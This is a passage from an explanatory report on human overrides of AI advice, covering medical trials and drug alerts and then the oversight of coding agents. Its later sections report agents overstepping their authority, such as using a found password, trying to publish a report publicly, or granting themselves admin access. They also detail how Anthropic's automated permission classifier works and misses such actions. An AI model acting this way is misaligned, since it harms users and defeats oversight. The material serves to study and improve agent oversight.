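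Each radiologist read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's history, and with both. For each finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers used three designs to guard against different problems.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 per condition |
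| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks before seeing a patient again |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it |

The second and third designs show how the same person's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction appears. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the correct answer. That average may differ from what was actually wrong with the patient, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it for only some patients.

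The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, and they took about 4% longer per case. Giving them the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the expert answer by 4%.

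The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions, but the helpful and harmful effects of its advice roughly cancelled out. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

The result gives some support to comparative overrides, because it shows that clinicians can have useful information that the software lacks. But it also shows that they may not combine this information well with the software's.

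### How they weighed the AI against their own reading

Agarwal and colleagues described each radiologist's final probability $p$ with the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,A + d\,H$$

$H$ is the log-odds from the radiologist's own reading, and $A$ is the strength of the AI's evidence on the same scale. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have $b = d = 1$, with $A$ counting only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*.

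In that version, the radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

A hypothetical case shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and the AI gives one patient a 50% chance of having it, which multiplies the odds by nine. The radiologist has also reached 50% from her own reading. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the right answer is 90%, and the 64% she reaches with the estimated weights is much too low. But if the AI reacted to the same faint shadow that she has already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing, so she should have stayed at 50% and 64% is too high.

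The harm comes from treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it overlaps with what the radiologist already knows. Underweighting the advice would not by itself make anyone worse off, because moving part of the way in the right direction still helps. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap moved the radiologist in the wrong direction, so the advice made those readings worse. The advice clearly improved accuracy in another 25%, where radiologists moved in the right direction without going too far. In the remaining half, where they could overshoot, it reduced accuracy slightly on average.

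Trying to fix overrides by telling doctors to trust the software more would reduce the first error but increase the second. Doctors would need to know when the software has detected something that they haven't, and they can't learn that from a single probability.

### Giving each case to one side

If people combine the evidence badly, it may be better not to have them combine it. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out, based only on the AI's prediction, who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed finding.

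For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI predicted with high confidence that the finding was absent, seeing the prediction improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone still did better. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing the prediction made their answers worse. A radiologist who sees the AI's prediction is therefore the best choice in few cases.

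If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, assisted readings would be best for many more cases. The researchers also calculated the policy from separate readings and didn't run it as a working system. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was uncertain about. The AI was also an older research model, so the 51% figure applies only to this experiment and hospitals shouldn't use it in their rules.

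Two of the same researchers later tested this kind of policy in fact-checking rather than medicine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 members of the American public to judge whether statements were true, with the help of probabilities from the language model GPT-4o. They used the results to estimate how accurate different arrangements would be.

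| Who decides | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 75.1% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. A second experiment with new participants tested the arrangements that involved people, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Dividing the cases between the AI and people produced nearly all of the gain. Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases left to them added only 0.3 points, because an assessment near 50% gives little information.

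The two studies explain people's underuse of the AI differently. The fact-checkers gave its assessments about the right weight but were far too sure of their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. If doctors are like this, showing them their own record would help more than persuading them that the software is accurate. A 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, suggests this may be true in radiology. It found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI help. Experience and unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict who would gain.

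### Drug alerts

Hospitals have far more experience with a simpler kind of advice, the drug alert. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most medication alerts from clinical decision support systems. Over three years at one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the share depended heavily on the type of alert.

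| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| Substitute because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Substitute because of the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

The 60% average is therefore almost useless for writing a rule. The hospital could switch off many of its duplicate-drug alerts and lose very little. Doctors were nearly always wrong to override the kidney-function alerts, so a good rule would make overriding them harder, perhaps by requiring a reason or a pharmacist's agreement.

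A study of six intensive care units at a Boston hospital from July 2016 to April 2017 also examined patient outcomes. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of about 24,000 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Reviewers found 16.5 cases of actual or possible drug-related harm per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

The sixfold difference suggests that the pharmacists' judgements reflected real differences in risk, since other reviewers assessed the harm without knowing how the pharmacists had rated the override. But it is based on only 56 cases of harm, and in 52 of them the drug was a possible cause rather than a definite one. It also does not show that following the alert would have prevented the harm, because a patient who needs a risky drug may also do badly without it.

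As with the bail judges, you can't tell from a count of overrides whose judgement is poor, because even the clinicians who override most often can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined interaction alerts in American primary care, where the software's owners had already removed many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate.

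A doctor who overrides an alert may still agree with it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1%, the reason was that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. If these doctors did what they said, they accepted the warning and prescribed the drug with precautions. The software recorded an override because it had no option for accepting the advice and continuing.

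Some override patterns look much more like doctors deliberately using extra information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes might make certain painkillers riskier. Doctors overrode 37% of them. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when they hadn't. Knowing that a patient has already tolerated a drug is a plausible reason to override a general genetic warning. It isn't a broken-leg case, though, because one uneventful course of tablets doesn't rule out harm from the next. The doctors distinguished between patients, but the override rates don't establish whether their decisions were right.

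### How false alarms hide true ones

Most drug alerts are false because serious problems are rare, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) for 20 drugs clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the percentage for all alerts would probably be higher.

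A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 that mattered. Reading each alert takes time and rarely changes anything, which is the same incentive problem Bastani and Cachon described for people who check a reliable AI.

According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding alerts can become a habit, and clinicians then overlook true alerts along with false ones. A doctor with this habit no longer compares her judgment with the software's in each case, because she has learned that hers is usually better.

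The Boston hospital offers some evidence of this. In May 2015 it replaced its own record system with a commercial one. Staff had refined the old system's alerts over the years. After the switch, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and override rates for some types of alert rose significantly. In the intensive care units, clinicians later overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts. About half of the kidney alert overrides that the pharmacists reviewed involved routine salts such as potassium, which had not triggered these alerts in the old system.

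But the same clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should not take. They could still tell one kind of alert from another, and they followed a kind that was usually right. None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of false alarms, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The best remedy is to remove the alerts that doctors are right to ignore. One alert in the Boston units warned that a patient was taking two blood thinners when the doctor was switching from one to the other, because the software still counted the first drug as active. Correcting that alert would make the remaining warnings about blood thinners more believable, whereas training doctors to read it more carefully would waste their time. A hospital can find other such alerts by reviewing a sample of overrides for each type of alert, including types that doctors seldom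 override.

### CoDoC

Another way to avoid badly judged overrides is to decide in advance which cases the clinician should handle. Google's CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow, was an early medical system of this kind. It is a form of learning to defer, but it leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small second program that decides whether to use the AI's answer.

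The program described in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient really had the disease for each past case. It does not use the medical image. It uses these three facts to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's answer if the AI has the better record at that patient's score, which usually happens when the score is very high or very low. Otherwise, it passes the case to a clinician.

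Simply choosing the two cut-off scores that worked best on past cases is unreliable, because disease is rare and many pairs of cut-offs can fit a small data set equally well. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases couldn't move the cut-offs very far. Users can choose how much weight to give missed disease and false alarms.

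On a British mammography data set, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard process, in which two people read each image and a third may settle disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. For tuberculosis, the researchers tried it with five commercial AI systems, and it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of them. With the other two, they showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have made a significant improvement. A score can support a comparative rule only if it indicates where the clinician is stronger.

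All of this came from historical data. The clinicians had read those images as part of an ordinary mix, so their past accuracy may not predict how they would do if an AI referred only the difficult ones to them.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work on real patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the rules for the AI group:

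1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist first reads the images unaided, then looks at marks the AI has placed on suspicious areas.
4. Radiologists recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the AI's finding is an obvious false positive.

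The AI decided which images got a second human reader, but it never cleared a woman by itself. For most examinations, the radiologist was free to disagree with the AI under an ordinary comparative rule. For the riskiest 1%, the default was reversed, and the radiologist could override the AI only on seeing an obvious mistake. That condition is close to a malfunction trigger based on unsafe output.

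The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors then diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

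| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether this group would have more interval cancers. It had 82, against 93 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is within the trial's preset limit of 20% more, so the new procedure is about as safe as the standard one, or safer, on this measure.

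Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began, compared with 45 in the standard group, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues found that about half the increase was in high-grade disease, which is riskier to leave untreated.

MASAI is the strongest evidence in medicine for deciding in advance where people should direct their attention. But it tested the whole procedure, so nobody can tell how much the allocation of second readings, the marks on the images and the recall rule each contributed to the benefit. All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, and only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. The trial had no group in which the AI decided cases by itself, so it can't show whether the single human reading of a low-risk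 image is worth the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening.

### Doctors with language models

A language model can discuss a whole case, so a doctor has to judge an argument as well as a score. Most trials have used written cases, which let researchers compare the performance of doctors using the model, doctors without it, and the model alone.

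In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in Nature Medicine, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024, tested 50 doctors on diagnosis. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

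Some doctors may have overridden correct advice, but the trial can't show how often. The doctors wrote their own questions to the model, while the researchers used a carefully prepared prompt when they tested the model alone. A doctor who used it to look up a symptom might never have seen the right diagnosis.

Researchers have to control the advice to measure overrides directly. Qazi and colleagues did so in a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the rest. The trial shows missed takeovers, because doctors who would probably have done well on their own followed a plausible mistake.

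The evidence that doctors accept wrong advice from language models is stronger than the evidence that they reject correct advice. The clearest sign of people rejecting correct advice is still the radiology experiment, where everyone received the same advice and the researchers could compare each person's answer before and after seeing it. A trial of language models could copy that design by recording the doctor's diagnosis before and after showing a fixed recommendation that is sometimes wrong, then counting the changes in each direction.

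A study in Nairobi suggests that the timing of alerts also matters. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics there, used a language model that reviewed each visit in the background. Like a drug alert, it could interrupt the clinician, but it did so only when it detected a potentially serious problem. The clinician made the final decision. Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 that, over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records.

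These trials used GPT-4 and closely related models, which current models have long surpassed. Doctors have fewer good reasons to override newer models, but the remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

### When the comparison goes out of date

A clinician's advantage over the software can shrink because the software improves or because the clinician gets worse. Budzyń and colleagues looked for a decline in clinicians' performance in a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

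The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of six percentage points is large for a measure hospitals use to judge the quality of colonoscopy.

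The study doesn't prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills. It compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them, such as the patient mix or workload. The difference remained after adjustment for age and sex, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The doctors might also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the AI, in which case they could recover quickly. Three months is too short to tell. The finding needs repeating elsewhere, preferably with some centres introducing the AI later to serve as a comparison.

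If the effect is real, it undermines both triggers. Suppose a hospital uses the doctors' detection rate from before the AI arrived to decide who should take over. It will expect them to find adenomas in 28% of patients when the AI fails, but they will find them in 22%. A malfunction trigger would still hand control to the doctors, because someone has to finish the examination, but the hospital would overestimate how well they would perform.

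Override rates change over time too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient deaths didn't change, which is reassuring, but deaths are too blunt a measure to show which explanation is correct. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The hospital could find out which group was right by confirming the diagnosis for a random sample of the disputed scans.

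Better software can end the human advantage even if nobody's skill declines. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still give people some statements, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The radiologists' advantage from clinical history could also disappear. They had it because privacy rules and the cost of preparing records had kept such information out of the AI's training, and neither obstacle is permanent.

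When a comparison supports an override rule, a hospital should therefore record its date, the software version, and how long the staff had been using the software. It should also repeat the comparison at regular intervals, even if the software stays the same. The simplest method is to have clinicians record their own answer on a random sample of cases before they see the AI's. This measures how well they do unaided, gives them some practice working that way, and takes a few extra minutes per case.

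## Applying the rules to software agents

A software agent can take hundreds of small actions in one session. While fixing a bug, a coding agent might read forty files, edit three of them, run the tests a dozen times and then delete a folder that the user still needs. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and the user can easily reverse many of the rest. Unlike a car halfway round a bend, an agent can also pause for an hour before running a command while someone decides whether to allow it.

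### Three ways to oversee an agent

An overseer can approve each action before the agent takes it, or watch the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. A third option is an automated check that allows safe actions, blocks risky ones and calls in a person when needed.

| Method | What prompts the overseer to act | What the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The agent stops and asks for permission | Judge the action, often from the text of a command |
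| Watch and interrupt | The overseer notices something they want to change | Follow the work closely enough to notice it |
| Automated check | The software can't resolve a risky action | Decide the few cases that the software passes on |

A person who approves or watches an agent's actions can follow either trigger. They might refuse a command because it is dangerous, or because they know a better way to do the job. An automated check that looks for unsafe or unauthorised actions applies only a malfunction trigger, because it doesn't estimate whether the user would do better.

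Developers combine these methods. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. "Watching" may often mean an occasional glance, since the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. Much of their oversight came earlier, when they set limits on the agent and planned the work with it.

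People also make many comparative decisions before the agent starts. In the survey, 59% of developers worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. A log of takeovers doesn't include these decisions, so it understates how often people apply the comparative trigger.

How much freedom developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained about 2%. If an organisation lets each developer decide how closely to oversee agents, similar work will therefore probably get very different amounts of oversight.

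### Approval fatigue

Approving every action may not be the safest method, because people who see the same kind of prompt all day tend to stop reading it. Security researchers call this *approval fatigue*, and it resembles the complacency of operators who watch a reliable plant.

According to the AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's data on their settings is more revealing, because 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

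Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid less attention to approval prompts over time. They approved familiar prompts almost automatically, and under time pressure they sometimes didn't review prompts at all. Repeated approval can therefore be a sign of fatigue rather than trust. If a tool stops prompting for a command after ten approvals, it may be relying on approvals the user gave out of fatigue.

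Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much less likely to approve its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, it was 70%, compared with 43% among those who didn't. That gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

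Prompts can also give the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of approval leads to damage.

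It may help overseers to see exactly what an agent will change. Developers in the survey who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line listings of changes to the code, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without checking, including destructive commands. These developers may have been more cautious to begin with, but a diff does give the overseer something specific to check.

### Testing people with a dangerous command

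To compare people with its automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the command, which is enough to calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

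| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the check. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If a tester and the check had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A comparative trigger depends on cases in which the person does better than the software, and this experiment had only six.

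Testers also got worse as sessions went on. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, whereas the check's rate stayed the same. Some of the testers' decline may be because people who click through quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later results.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to every overseer. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. An engineer guarding her company's customer database would probably read more carefully. The experiment also scored only responses to dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every prompt would have got a perfect score while making the agent useless.

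Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions using the automated check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own settings. If people use manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning the method to users who agree to take part.

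### Rejecting commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. This may be because people judge better when they compare approaches than when they look for faults. Users reviewing a plan can consider whether they would do the job that way, and they may reject it because they know, for example, that a colleague is about to replace the code the agent wants to repair. To judge a permission request, they have to spot a danger in a single command, usually after the last fifty were fine.

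However, a rejection rate doesn't measure judgement. Someone who tossed a coin would reject half of all plans without assessing any of them. Users should reject few commands because most are safe, but a plan is a first draft that they can often improve. Rejecting a plan before work starts wastes little effort and may just be a convenient way to add a detail. Plans are also usually easier to read than commands and appear less often.

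The reasons developers give for intervening fit the same explanation but don't prove it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers may be better at noticing a wrong direction than a dangerous command, or agents may go in the wrong direction more often than they try to run dangerous commands.

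An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same planted flaw to half the participants as a step in a plan and to the other half as a command awaiting permission. The researchers would also count how often each group rejected sound plans or safe commands. If the group reviewing plans caught many more flaws without wrongly rejecting more often, organisations would have good reason to move human approval from commands to plans.

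For now, the better argument for approving plans is that the user makes one decision instead of dozens. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plan approval among the ways existing designs reduce fatigue. But plan approval can't replace a check on individual actions, because agents improvise. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The user could have approved a sensible plan without any warning that this would happen.

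### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of the check. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would cover almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
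3. Everything else goes to a language model that acts as a classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material more carefully and makes the final decision.
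6. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls the user.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real *overeager* actions. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The error rates, from March 2026, were:

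| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 17% also isn't comparable with the 11% the check missed in the experiment with paid testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Overeager actions are harder to classify because they resemble ordinary problem-solving.

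A wrong block is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once. Suppose a wrong block wastes half a minute and a harmful action takes an hour to repair. The threshold for acting on an alarm, $C/(B+C)$, is then 0.8%, and blocking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above that. If every block took five minutes of a person's time instead, the threshold would be about 8%.

The second stage is needed because even quick retries add up. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is overeager. Over 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 overeager actions and wrongly block about 8,500 safe ones. The two stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. With the same assumed retry and repair times, the second stage saves about 67 hours of retries and adds about 10 hours of repairs. It would lose more time than it saves if an overeager action took more than six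 and a half hours to repair, as the loss of a production database might.

The second stage also protects the user from constant interruptions by cutting wrong blocks from 8.5% of safe actions to 0.4%. A session would then reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 safe actions instead of about 235. Even with both stages, only 83 of the 483 blocks in this example would be correct, or about one in six. The design sends blocks to the agent first, which avoids the approval fatigue that would probably return if each block went straight to a person.

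But retries aren't always harmless, as Vasudev and colleagues found with their critic, so an organisation should run a pilot on its own tasks before assuming that blocks do little harm.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Here the user has information that the system lacks, because they know what they meant. An outside team, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), stress-tested the check in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that the check failed to refer some actions it should have when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

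Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful for long. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It made the check the default on several plans in August, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start with it on every plan. More users will therefore see a permission prompt only after the software has found a problem.

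### When the check calls a person

A check that refers the right cases to a person still depends on the person's answer. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

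One group approved every action, and a second saw only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| Method | People | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
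| Automated check | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven extra actions to the user, but only three of the 11 required ones. Seven of these users' ten prompts were therefore about something they hadn't asked for, compared with seven of 18 for people who had to approve every action. They were no more suspicious, though, and approved 46% of the extra actions. Removing false alarms may prevent fatigue over a long day, but in this short session it didn't make people better at recognising the real ones.

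This experiment measured how often people approved actions beyond the assigned tasks, not how often they approved harmful ones. A traveller might welcome some of the extra actions, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. For example, more than 80% of the people in each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. No real money or messages were involved.

The standing rules did worst because they mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan can't explain why this group approved more than the others. If an organisation writes a malfunction trigger that makes an agent ask someone before every kind of risky action, the protection depends on how carefully that person reviews each request. The rule should be "never" for actions that nobody should approve in the middle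 of a task, such as sending customer data outside the company.

For the remaining cases, the prompt could show the user's request beside what the command would do. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. If the prompt showed only the command, the user would need to know what the role allows to notice the mismatch. Showing the request and the resulting access together would make it easy to see. Nobody has tested whether this wording helps, but it would draw on the user's knowledge of what they meant, which the check tends to get wrong.

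### Who interrupts, and why

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, used records of Claude Code sessions to study how oversight changes with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from the user's message until it stops.)

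Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The software required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect users finding the setting they wanted. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it early, which would make the experienced group different from the start.

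Overseers who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily interrupt it more effectively. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at resolving silent defects. People with more programming skill did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. An organisation choosing overseers should therefore look first for people who can do the task themselves.

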